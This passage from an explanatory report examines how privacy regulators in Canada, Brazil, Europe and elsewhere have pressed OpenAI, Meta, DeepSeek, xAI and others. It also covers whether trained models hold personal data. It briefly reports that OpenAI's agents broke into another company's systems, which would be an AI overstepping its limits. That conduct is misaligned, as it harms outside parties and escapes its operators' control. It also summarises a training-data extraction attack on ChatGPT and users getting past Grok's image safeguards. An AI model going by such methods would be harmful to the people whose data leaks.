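The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not do so, because their laws define consent more strictly than the federal one. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) states that none of OpenAI's improvements could meet this basic requirement for consent. The laws also differ on accuracy. In British Columbia, an inaccurate answer broke the law only if somebody used it to make a decision about the person or disclosed it to another organisation, according to a footnote in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's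 *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, took what he called a pragmatic view. His office gave three main reasons: OpenAI now filtered personal data out of its training material, it had retired the models in question, and people had become more aware that AI developers use public posts. The third reason is troubling because it means that a practice most people did not expect can become lawful if companies continue it until it is widely known.

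Scassa thinks that the federal office stretched implied consent until it was closer to "fantasy". In her view, it used consent in place of legitimate interest, a legal basis that exists in Europe but not in Canadian law. She blames the law more than the regulator, and sees value in a negotiated solution that probably avoided a lawsuit. The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta took the alternative position. Taken literally, their finding means that OpenAI cannot lawfully train on scraped personal data, which would rule out the usual way of building a chatbot. Both commissioners can issue binding orders, but neither used the findings to order OpenAI to stop. They joined the recommendations and agreed to monitor OpenAI's progress.

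### What OpenAI changed and promised

OpenAI mostly denied breaking the law, but it made changes during the investigation. The most important is a tool that detects names, telephone numbers and other personal details in scraped and licensed data and masks them before training. OpenAI also uses it on the chats it trains on. The company said that it had begun testing answers about people for accuracy and had set rules on how long it keeps data, and that ChatGPT could now search the web and cite its sources. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025.

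After further talks, it made commitments with deadlines.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Publish a post in English and French about its privacy practices, and promote it in the Canadian media |
| 6 August 2026 | Explain the sources of its training data more plainly; warn people who use ChatGPT without logging in that it may review their chats and train on them |
| 6 November 2026 | Make copies of users' data easier to read; confirm that it no longer trains on retired datasets; test a safeguard against revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' children and other young relatives |
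| Every quarter until it has met them all | Send the four regulators evidence of its progress |

All three deadlines have passed. The quarterly reports go to the regulators, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI met the later deadlines.

These promises require little of OpenAI, since most of them concern explanations and warnings. The filter is a more substantial change, but it is hard to tell how much Canadian pressure led to it. OpenAI was also dealing with European regulators, and it would have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with better models anyway. It had another reason to cooperate with Canadian authorities in 2026. According to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*, OpenAI had flagged the account of the suspect in that February's mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge months before the attack but had not told the police.

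### The federal commissioner's missing powers

Canada's federal commissioner can investigate and make recommendations, but he cannot order a company to follow them or fine it for refusing. If a company refuses, he can take it to the Federal Court, which considers the matter afresh. This can take years. A 2018 complaint about Facebook led to an investigation and then a court case, which the Supreme Court of Canada heard in March 2026.

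Dufresne (2026) called for updated privacy laws when he announced the OpenAI findings in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*. The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the bill would allow fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and up to C$25 million or 5% for certain offences.

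The bill would give these powers to a new commission rather than to the present commissioner. The commission would be responsible for both private-sector privacy law and online safety, and the Cabinet would appoint the member in charge of privacy. The law professor Michael Geist considers this the bill's most consequential feature. The new regulator would have stronger powers than Dufresne's office but might be less independent of the government, because Dufresne's office answers to Parliament.

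None of this has changed the commissioner's position so far. The bill had not been debated at second reading by late July (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026) and was still pending when members returned in September (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). Geist estimates that even if the bill passes, it may not take effect until about 2030 (reported in Parliament Audit, *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, 2026).

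### Meta's two months in Brazil

On 26 June 2024 Meta introduced a new privacy policy in Brazil that allowed it to train AI models on people's public posts. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend that part of the policy and stop the training, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD doubted that legitimate interest could justify the training, particularly where posts revealed sensitive information. It also criticised Meta for not explaining the change clearly, making it hard for people to object, and not protecting children's data.

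A year of disobeying the order would have cost Meta about R$18 million in fines (a little over US$3 million at the time), which was tiny for a company of its size. But Brazil was one of Meta's largest markets, with about 102 million Facebook users. Brazilian judges had also shown they were willing to block a large service, having blocked Meta's WhatsApp several times in 2015 and 2016. Meta criticised the order as a setback for innovation, and in July it switched off the generative AI features it already offered in Brazil while it negotiated.

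The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Under the plan, Meta would tell users about the training by email and through notices in its apps. It would provide a simpler form for objecting, which people without an account could also use. It would not train on the data of anyone under 18 until the ANPD had finished its investigation. Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil that October.

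Meta could still train on adults' public posts without asking for consent, which was what it most wanted. It had paused similar plans in Europe without a formal order, after talks with the Irish regulator, but the Brazilian order led to a quicker settlement.

### Powers and market interest compared

| Case | Regulator's powers | Developer's interest in the market | Ordered or agreed | Time | What changed |
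|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek in Italy | Bans, and fines that are hard to collect in China | None, according to DeepSeek | Ban on processing data about people in Italy | 2 days from first letter to ban | DeepSeek withdrew the app before the ban |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | Orders and fines | Enough to appoint a representative and bring the app back | Suspension of downloads, then recommendations | 12 weeks from first letter to findings | Chats no longer sent to Volcano Engine; opt-out from training; privacy policy in Korean |
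| DeepSeek in Berlin | As in Italy, but the regulator chose a non-binding notice | An app in German | Request to DeepSeek, then notice to Apple and Google | 7 weeks from request to notice | App still available in August 2025 |
| OpenAI in Canada | Orders in three provinces; only recommendations at federal level | Several million monthly users | Recommendations and dated commitments | 3 years | Filter for training data; clearer notices; rules on keeping data |
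| Meta in Brazil | Orders and modest fines | About 102 million Facebook users | Suspension of training, then a compliance plan | 2 months | Direct notices; easier objection; no training on minors' data |

These cases suggest that a developer's interest in keeping a market matters more than the regulator's formal powers. OpenAI and Meta both had many users to lose, and both negotiated, although Canada's federal regulator had no binding powers and Meta could easily have paid the fine it faced in Brazil. The Garante had stronger powers on paper than either regulator but obtained less from DeepSeek. Formal powers may still affect how quickly a company changes its practices. The ANPD's order stopped Meta's training at once, while OpenAI could keep offering ChatGPT in Canada throughout a three-year investigation.

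Three developers are far too few to establish this, and they differ in many ways besides their interest in the market. DeepSeek is Chinese, and the most serious complaint against it in Berlin concerned Chinese law, which it cannot change. Meta has a Brazilian subsidiary whose assets a court could seize, so Brazil did not have to rely only on Meta's interest in its market to enforce its order. The outcomes may also depend on what each regulator asked for. OpenAI and Meta accepted terms that let them keep training on public data, and nobody knows what either would have done if a regulator had insisted on a complete stop.

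A company's interest in a market is also hard to measure separately from its behaviour. User numbers are a fair guide for OpenAI and Meta. For DeepSeek, the main evidence that it cared about South Korea is that it cooperated there, which is what its interest is supposed to explain. Comparable figures for its users and revenue in Italy and South Korea in January 2025 would be a better test, because they would show what it stood to lose in each country before either regulator wrote to it.

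## What can a regulator order a developer to do to a trained model?

In principle, a European data protection authority can order a developer to delete a trained model, but no authority is known to have done this to a large language model. Regulators have instead got developers to change things other than the model itself, such as notices, objection forms, training data and filters. What an authority can order depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data after training. If it does, any company that stores or runs the model is processing personal data, and the GDPR applies to the model itself. If it does not, an authority can act mainly on the data that go into the model and the answers it produces.

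### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that a large language model does not store personal data. The argument starts from how these models handle text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and turns each token into a number. Training then adjusts billions of parameters that record how tokens relate to one another. The name Mia Müller, for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model has no entry for her and has only learned that "ller" often follows "Mü", much as it has learned other patterns of German.

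The authority contrasted these fragments with things that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, and "ller" does not. The authority drew three conclusions:

- Storing a model is not processing personal data.
- People can ask for access, correction or erasure in relation to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not the model.
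- A company may use a model even if the developer trained it illegally.

Whether a model contains personal data depends on whether somebody can get the information back out. The argument from fragments would also exempt a text file containing a medical record, because the file's individual letters do not relate to anybody. The Hamburg authority's better argument is that extracting the information takes disproportionate effort, and EU law disregards ways of identifying people that are illegal or impractical.

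Experiments have weakened that argument. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced passages from its training data, some with personal details. The queries cost about $200. The Hamburg Commissioner replied that this sum left out the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text to confirm they were real. But somebody who extracts a telephone number can check it by calling, without making that comparison.

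Models memorise some texts more than others. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's published model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, but not most of the books they tested. Text that appears many times on the web is more likely to stay in a model than text that appears once, so a model is more likely to have memorised facts about a celebrity than the caption under the Polish rower's regatta photograph.

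The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), which Ireland's regulator had requested, rejects a general answer. Under the Opinion, information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. An authority should accept that a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that somebody could extract personal data from the model directly
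- that somebody could obtain personal data by querying it, on purpose or by accident

Both risks depend on the means that people are reasonably likely to use. An unknown number of people can try unknown methods on a published model, so it needs stronger protection than one that only a company's employees can reach. Some models, such as a voice generator tuned to imitate a particular person, can never pass.

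The EDPB also expects the developer to prove its claim. Tests against known attacks show only that the model resists those attacks. A regulator that is not convinced by the developer's documents can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, which gives regulators some leverage even where nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

The Opinion leaves a lot to each authority's discretion. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might", and expected authorities to diverge. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had proposed that whether a model contains personal data should depend on the prompts people are likely to use in each application. Under this test, the same model could contain personal data when it runs a people-search tool but not when it summarises invoices.

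The Court of Justice has not ruled on AI models, but it clarified the meaning of personal data in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and given the comments to an outside firm with codes in place of names. The Court held that opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, and that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). Whether they are depends partly on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, as Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains.

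If courts apply this reasoning to models, the same model could contain personal data for one company and not for another. The developer has the training data and the expertise to find out what the model memorised, while a small company that runs a copy may have neither. The ruling gives less support to Hamburg's main claim that the contents of a language model do not relate to any person, whoever holds the model.

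### What follows if the training was unlawful?

A developer needs a legal basis for training on personal data even if the finished model contains no personal data. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the EDPB tells authorities to check, in order, whether the interest is legitimate, whether the training is necessary for it, and whether people's rights outweigh it. Training on personal data is not necessary if a model that uses none would serve the purpose, and the authority should also ask whether the developer needed as much personal data as it used. When the authority weighs people's rights, a mention of training in a privacy policy does not prove that people expected it.

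Safeguards can tip the balance in the developer's favor, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. A developer could replace real names with fake ones, let people opt out without giving a reason, or wait between collecting data and using it so that people have time to object. An authority that finds the balance tilted against a developer can therefore ask for specific changes, roughly as regulators did in Italy and Ireland.

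If the developer fails the test, the consequences depend on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data.

| Who uses the model | Personal data still in it? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | An order to delete the data also prevents their later use. The unlawful training counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interest to run the model |
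| Another company | Yes | The company should have checked that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk |
| Either | No, the developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect its use. The GDPR still covers personal data that users later type in |

In the second case, a regulator could put pressure on a developer it cannot reach. Suppose the Warsaw start-up builds its homework assistant on the model from Seoul. The start-up should ask where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has ruled against the developer. If there is such a ruling, the start-up cannot claim it did not know. The Polish authority could then act against the start-up, which has an office and a bank account in Poland, and the company in Seoul might lose European users.

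Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that such checks would take considerable effort. A small company can hardly audit billions of web pages, so it will probably look for published rulings. The Garante's finding that OpenAI had no legal basis for training would have been an obvious warning, but the court in Rome annulled that decision. If the Hamburg authority is right, the company would not have to check at all.

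### Remedies that leave the model as it is

An authority has to choose a proportionate remedy. The EDPB suggests that it consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible.

The mildest remedies are to require a developer to notify people about the training and let them opt out of having their data used in future training. Neither removes anything from an existing model. Both cost little more than a web form and the staff to handle requests. Regulators have required them several times. The Garante made them conditions of ChatGPT's return to Italy, and Brazil's regulator accepted similar measures from Meta.

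An output filter is separate software that checks a model's answers and blocks or changes some of them before the user sees them. It is much cheaper than retraining, but the information stays in the model. A filter can protect people from ordinary users of a chatbot, but anyone who downloads a published model can run it without the filter. Filters also make mistakes. If the rower shares her name with a dentist, a filter that blocks the name will block answers about both. Meta added its filter after talks with the Irish regulator, without an order.

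A developer can also remove personal data before training its next model. It can drop whole websites, delete the records of people who have objected, or mask names and telephone numbers automatically. The main drawbacks are the computing needed to scan billions of pages and the loss of some useful text. The tools also miss some personal data, such as the 100 million faces left unblurred in CommonPool. Regulators have obtained this remedy in several forms. X agreed to stop using a set of Europeans' posts, OpenAI introduced a masking tool during the Canadian investigation, and several companies promised the Irish regulator not to train on messages their agents extract. People benefit only when the new model replaces the old one, but large developers replace their models often.

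### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The only certain method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. If a developer instead trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers, it can remove a record by retraining only the model that used it. Developers do not usually build large language models this way.

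The methods that cost far less than retraining are approximate. The developer gives the finished model some additional training that makes it less likely to produce a particular text, or edits the parameters that seem most responsible for a fact. Each time, the developer has to check that the information is gone and that the model still works. The Hamburg Commissioner doubted that anyone could adjust particular parameters without putting the whole model at risk. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten information by giving a model a little more training, which suggests that some methods hide information without removing it.

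Unlearning is better suited to complaints about information learned from a specific text than to complaints about fabricated claims. If a model learned from a news site that the rower had injured her back, the developer can target that text. If the model generates a false claim about a doping ban that appears nowhere in its training data, the developer has no such text to target. The false answer comes from general patterns, such as how often athletes' names appear near reports of doping. The developer can still train the model to refuse questions about her or to answer "I don't know".

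No data protection authority is known to have ordered a developer to make a large language model unlearn something. The EDPB mentions unlearning as a voluntary safeguard. It suggests that developers let people report that a model has repeated their data and explain how to reproduce the answer, so that the developer can test ways of removing the data. It says only that these techniques "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data. An order to unlearn would be hard to supervise, because an authority can confirm that a model no longer gives a particular answer but not that nobody could recover it.

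### Deleting the model

The EDPB says an authority may order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that is impossible, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether the developer could remedy the breach another way, such as by retraining. Italian law also bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection law.

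Deleting a model is technically simple as long as the developer controls every copy. It becomes harder if the developer has built other models from it, and impossible once the developer has published the parameters. The developer loses what it spent on training and has no product until it has a replacement. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

The best precedents for making a company delete a model come from the United States. In 2021 the FTC settled allegations that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected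 children's data without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images it had collected for facial recognition, and the algorithms derived from them, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

Such orders are meant to stop a company from profiting from data it had no right to use. If it deletes only the data, it still benefits from a better model. But all three companies settled, so no court had to rule on a company's objections to deletion. Their systems were also fairly specialised, so deleting them did not take a general tool away from millions of people.

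Proportionality would be the main obstacle to a similar order against a large language model. Clearview built its database to identify people, so its product is closely linked to the harm. Even so, it is not known to have obeyed any foreign order to delete the database. A general-purpose model has many uses that affect nobody's privacy, and the rower's data contribute almost nothing to them. A court would probably ask why the authority had not required a filter or a cleaner dataset instead. Amazon's fine failed in Luxembourg partly because of proportionality, and deleting a model could cost a developer far more than that fine.

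Such an order would also affect people outside the authority's country. The Polish authority can tell a company to stop offering a chatbot in Poland, but the model has no separate part for Poland that the company could delete. The order might also come too late. OpenAI had already retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by the time the Canadian commissioners published their findings about those models.

The threat of deletion may still matter in negotiations, because a developer that faces even a small chance of losing its main model has a reason to accept milder remedies.

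### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the Council of the EU agreed its own version in October 2026. Both versions would add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. The table compares the main changes. Its sources are Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* and ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* for the Commission's version, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, for the Council's.

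| Matter | GDPR today | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for training | Legitimate interest is possible, according to the EDPB | Article 88c would confirm legitimate interest, unless another law requires consent | Article 88bis keeps this idea |
| Objections | People can object on grounds relating to their own situation | A right to opt out | The existing right to object applies, whatever the legal basis |
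| Special category data | Prohibited without an exception | A new exception for AI | An exception for data collected incidentally. The company must delete what it finds or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of answers and away from third parties |
| Definition of personal data | Covers anyone who is identifiable | Excludes data if the company holding them has no reasonable means of identifying the person | Unchanged, but coded data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the person |

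The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported the proposed Article 88c in February 2026 on condition that it included safeguards, Agence Europe (2026) reported. In April the member governments rejected the article altogether, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October they had restored it under a new number. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. Germany's known objections, however, concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

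None of this was law in early December 2026. The European Parliament still had to agree its position before negotiations with the Council could begin. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In October, Rudl expected Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, but the pause in its talks may delay that.

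Commentators disagree about what the Council's Article 88bis would do. Cornelißen reads it as keeping the balancing test, because it refers to the existing legitimate-interest provision, which includes that test. noyb's *AI* (2026) says the article would automatically treat a company's interest in AI as stronger than people's rights, and that the promised safeguards only restate existing duties.

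Cornelißen's reading fits the reference to the existing provision better. But noyb's reading is also plausible, because companies can already rely on legitimate interest and a court may assume that a new article is meant to change something. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, supports the article because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe. That uncertainty is also one of regulators' main sources of leverage.

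### How the amendments would affect leverage

Two legal risks currently make European regulators' threats credible. The first is that an authority may find a developer had no legal basis for training. The Garante raised this objection, among others, to ChatGPT in 2023, and Ireland asked Meta to wait partly because the law was unclear. The second is Article 9's prohibition on processing special category data. The Court of Justice has held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. Almost any large web crawl contains such an item.

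The Council's version would reduce both risks. An authority could still argue that a particular developer had collected too much data or ignored people's rights, but it would be harder to argue that training was unlawful in itself. If a dataset contained a few health records, the developer would have to remove or suppress them, but the whole dataset would not be prohibited. Bans and deletion orders would therefore be harder to justify. Authorities would keep their powers to demand information, enforce people's objections and require clear notices.

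The earlier model of leverage shows why this matters even if regulators rarely carry out their threats. Disobeying costs a developer *P + qM* on average, where *P* is the collectable penalty, *M* is the market's value, and *q* is the chance of losing that market. Suppose, using invented figures, that *P* is €20 million, *M* is €300 million, and the amendments lower *q* from 10% to 3%.

| | Before | After |
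|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of disobeying, *P + qM* | €50 million | €29 million |
| Better notices and an opt-out, costing €5 million | Comply | Comply |
| Cleaning the training data, costing €40 million | Comply | Refuse |

Regulators would still get cheap changes, but expensive ones would be harder to get. If courts adopted noyb's reading, *q* would fall further, because an authority could hardly ever claim that people's rights outweighed the developer's interest.

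The Council's version could also help regulators. A duty to delete sensitive data once the developer finds them is much easier to state in an order and defend in court than a decision under today's balancing test, which involves a complicated judgment that the developer can dispute in every part. But because the duty covers only data the developer finds, the developer might not look very hard unless the final law also requires it to search.

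The amendments would change little for a company with no assets or customers in the EU, because they affect what is lawful but not whether anyone can collect a fine. Clearview would probably gain nothing from the Council's exception for sensitive data, since it collects images of faces on purpose. The amendments would most affect developers with big European businesses, which are also the companies regulators have obtained the most from.

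## Which AI safety problems does data protection law cover?

Data protection law covers AI harms that involve information about a person, such as a fake nude image, a false accusation by a chatbot or a leak of private conversations. Regulators have used it against a companion chatbot, an "undressing" app and the image generator in xAI's Grok. The law is far less useful against severe risks. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and no data protection authority is known to have acted in response.

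### What each duty demands of a developer

Seven provisions of the GDPR matter most for safety.

| Provision | What the company must do | Safety problem it helps with | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 35, impact assessment | Assess the risks and plan safeguards before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk | Launching a product without considering how people might misuse it | Abilities of a model that have nothing to do with personal data |
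| Article 36, prior consultation | Consult the authority before starting, if the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce | Launching a product despite a known danger | Risks that the company has underestimated |
| Article 25, protection by design | Build data protection safeguards into the product from the start | Missing age checks, weak filters | Safeguards unrelated to personal data |
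| Article 32, security | Protect personal data as well as the risk requires, and test the protection regularly | Theft or leaks of chats and training data | Systems that hold no personal data |
| Article 33, breach notification | Tell the authority about a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Companies hiding incidents | Dangerous behaviour that exposes nobody's data |
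| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | Keep personal data accurate, and correct or erase errors promptly | False claims about people | False claims about anything else |
| Article 22, automated decisions | Avoid purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless an exception applies | Software that dismisses workers or refuses loans | Decisions that a human really makes, and actions that are not decisions about a person |

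Articles 35 and 36 come closest to a safety review before launch. Suppose the Warsaw start-up wants its homework assistant to detect from pupils' messages whether they are depressed. It would first have to assess what could go wrong, such as a teacher seeing a mistaken result. If it found no way to reduce a high risk, it would have to consult the Polish authority, which would have eight weeks to reply, or 14 in a complex case, and could forbid the feature. But the start-up writes the assessment itself. If it concludes that its safeguards are good enough, it does not have to consult the authority, so a company that underestimates a danger avoids the review.

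Ireland's voluntary reviews can pick up risks that a company has missed, but they often focus on transparency, which came up in 72% of the decisions by the Irish regulator's supervision staff (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Transparency concerns what companies tell people about their products, which matters for privacy but does little to show whether a product is safe.

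The security duty in Article 32 usually concerns ordinary failures. France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined a company €5 million for storing customers' passwords in readable form (*Conservation des mots de passe clients en clair*). The duty could also apply to the theft of an AI model, which worries safety researchers because a thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions. If a model's parameters contain personal data, as the EDPB thinks they can, the developer has to protect them. But the required level of protection depends on the risk to the people whose data are in the model, so a developer could comply and still fall well short of the security needed to keep a dangerous model from a foreign intelligence service.

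Article 22 has led to one of the largest fines under the GDPR. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*. The French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, partly about software that cut them off from the platform temporarily or for good. The case shows that regulators can punish a company severely when it lets software decide whether somebody can work. But it took six years, and most of what chatbots and AI agents do is not a decision about a person in Article 22's sense.

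The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover for inaccurate data and unlawful automated decisions, and 2% for breaches of the other five provisions in the table. A company that launches a risky product without an impact assessment therefore faces the 2% maximum, unless the authority also finds a breach of a basic principle.

### Replika and the protection of children

Replika is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, Italy's Garante restricted Replika's American developer, Luka, from processing data about people in Italy. It did the same to OpenAI eight weeks later. The Garante objected that the app had no age check and an inadequate privacy policy, and that its replies could be unsuitable for children and vulnerable people.

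The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), its decision at the end of the case, describes what happened next. Luka blocked users in Italy and asked the Garante to lift the order. On 22 June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend it if Luka did six things:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered
- put an age gate on every registration page
- stop children from trying again with a different date of birth
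- give users an easy way to see, correct or delete their data, or object to its use
- submit a plan for keeping out people under 18
- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies

Luka reported in July that it had met all six conditions. A child who entered their real age would have to wait 24 hours before trying again, and anyone who mentioned in a chat that they were under 18 would have to confirm their age. Luka also promised to stop offering sexual conversations to users in Italy, but it would keep a paid version with romantic content that required users to enter a payment card.

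The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and ordered it to bring its processing into line with the GDPR. Luka had breached rules on the legal basis for processing, what it told users, data minimisation and data protection by design, according to the EDPB's summary. Luka challenged the decision in court, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled.

These measures dealt with children's access to the app and barely addressed whether it was safe for the adults it was meant for. None of the six conditions required Luka to test whether Replika encouraged self-harm or made lonely people dependent on it. The reporting tool could improve later replies, but only after someone had received a harmful one. The Garante might have asked for more on the ground that users were telling the chatbot about their mental health. It would still have had to explain why a harmful reply was a data protection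 problem, which is easier when the user is a child who should not have had access to the app.

The case also shows how a developer can try to argue that data protection law does not cover its training. Luka said it improved its model with users' reactions and short extracts from their chats, after removing names and contact details and shuffling the extracts. It claimed that the result could not be linked to anyone. Yet it also cited legitimate interest as its legal basis for the training, which it would not have needed if no personal data were involved. Removing names is itself processing of personal data, and an extract about someone's divorce may identify them even without their name. The Garante left the lawfulness of the training to a separate inquiry.

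### ClothOff and a developer out of reach

ClothOff is a website where people upload a photograph of somebody and receive a fake nude version. It is run by a company in the British Virgin Islands. On 1 October 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, declared the company's data processing unlawful and restricted its use of data about people in Italy with immediate effect (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*).

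The Garante found that the company did too little to keep children off the site or to stop users from uploading pictures of children. It also found that the company lacked proper safeguards for the data of the people in the photographs, and it objected that the word "Fake" on the finished images was barely visible and easy to remove. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists protection by design among the provisions the Garante applied.

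Data protection law fits this case unusually well. If a stranger uploaded the Polish rower's regatta photograph, the site would be using a picture of her to produce another without her knowledge. A regulator would not need to establish how the model works or what its training data contained. The harm comes directly from the use of personal data, so an order to stop that use would also stop the harm.

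Such an order may be hard to enforce, because the operator has no known assets in Italy and anonymous operators of a site like this have little reputation to protect. It is unclear whether the operator obeyed. According to MLex (2026), the Garante's annual report for 2025 described women, minors and public figures as the main victims of deepfakes.

### Grok's sexualised images

The Grok case involved companies with much more to lose. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok, and many used it to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. Canada's federal privacy commissioner took no position on the exact number, and X and xAI did not deny that there had been such images.

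Regulators in three countries opened cases within about a month.

| Regulator | Opened | Companies | Main questions | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | 15 January 2026 | X and xAI | Consent; whether the purpose was appropriate | Findings against both companies on 11 June; not resolved at that date |
| United Kingdom | 3 February 2026 | X's Irish company and xAI | Use of personal data in Grok; its potential to produce harmful sexual images and videos | No decision known |
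| Ireland | 17 February 2026 | X's Irish company | Basic principles, legal basis, protection by design, impact assessment | No decision known |

The ICO (2026) announced the British investigations after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including children, without their consent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had been in talks with X for several weeks before it began its formal inquiry. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission investigates X over ‘nudification’ of images via Grok* (2026) reports that the inquiry will examine whether X built privacy into the product from the start and carried out a proper impact assessment.

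The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the best evidence so far of how such assessments work in practice. X had assessed an image model that Grok began using in December 2024, but did not update the assessment to cover its July 2025 replacement until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had assessed Grok in general, but did not separately assess the Grok account that posts its pictures publicly on X, because it considered the account only another way to use the same functions. The commissioner disagreed because publishing a fake nude image does far more damage than showing it to one user.

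xAI had thought of the danger. Its assessment mentioned that people might use Grok to make images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk because of its safeguards, and did not consider that large numbers of users might get past them. Under the GDPR, a company with that rating would have had no duty to consult an authority before launch. An impact assessment can therefore make a company write down a danger without making it take the danger seriously.

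X and xAI argued that users were responsible for the pictures because they wrote the prompts. The commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool, collected the photographs and made the service available for profit. They had obtained no consent from the people shown. He accepted that checking everyone's consent might be impractical, but held that this made effective safeguards more necessary. The companies took more than ten days after starting their crisis procedure to introduce the main technical restrictions. X said these roughly halved the violations, but did not say how many there had been.

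The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that it was safe. They refused. They agreed to his other recommendations:

- a formal process for identifying privacy problems before launching new products
- an annual audit of the safeguards by an independent outside party
- regular checks for sexualised images that get past the safeguards
- a progress report on better warnings and risk assessments

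A safety regulator might demand measures like these. The commissioner derived them from general rules about consent and appropriate purposes, without a law on AI. But he could not impose them, as the refusal to suspend the tool shows. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced the findings, he again asked for the power to issue orders and impose fines. The companies had six months from receiving the report to set up the formal process, so if they received it on the day of publication, the deadline falls in mid-December 2026.

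### False statements about people

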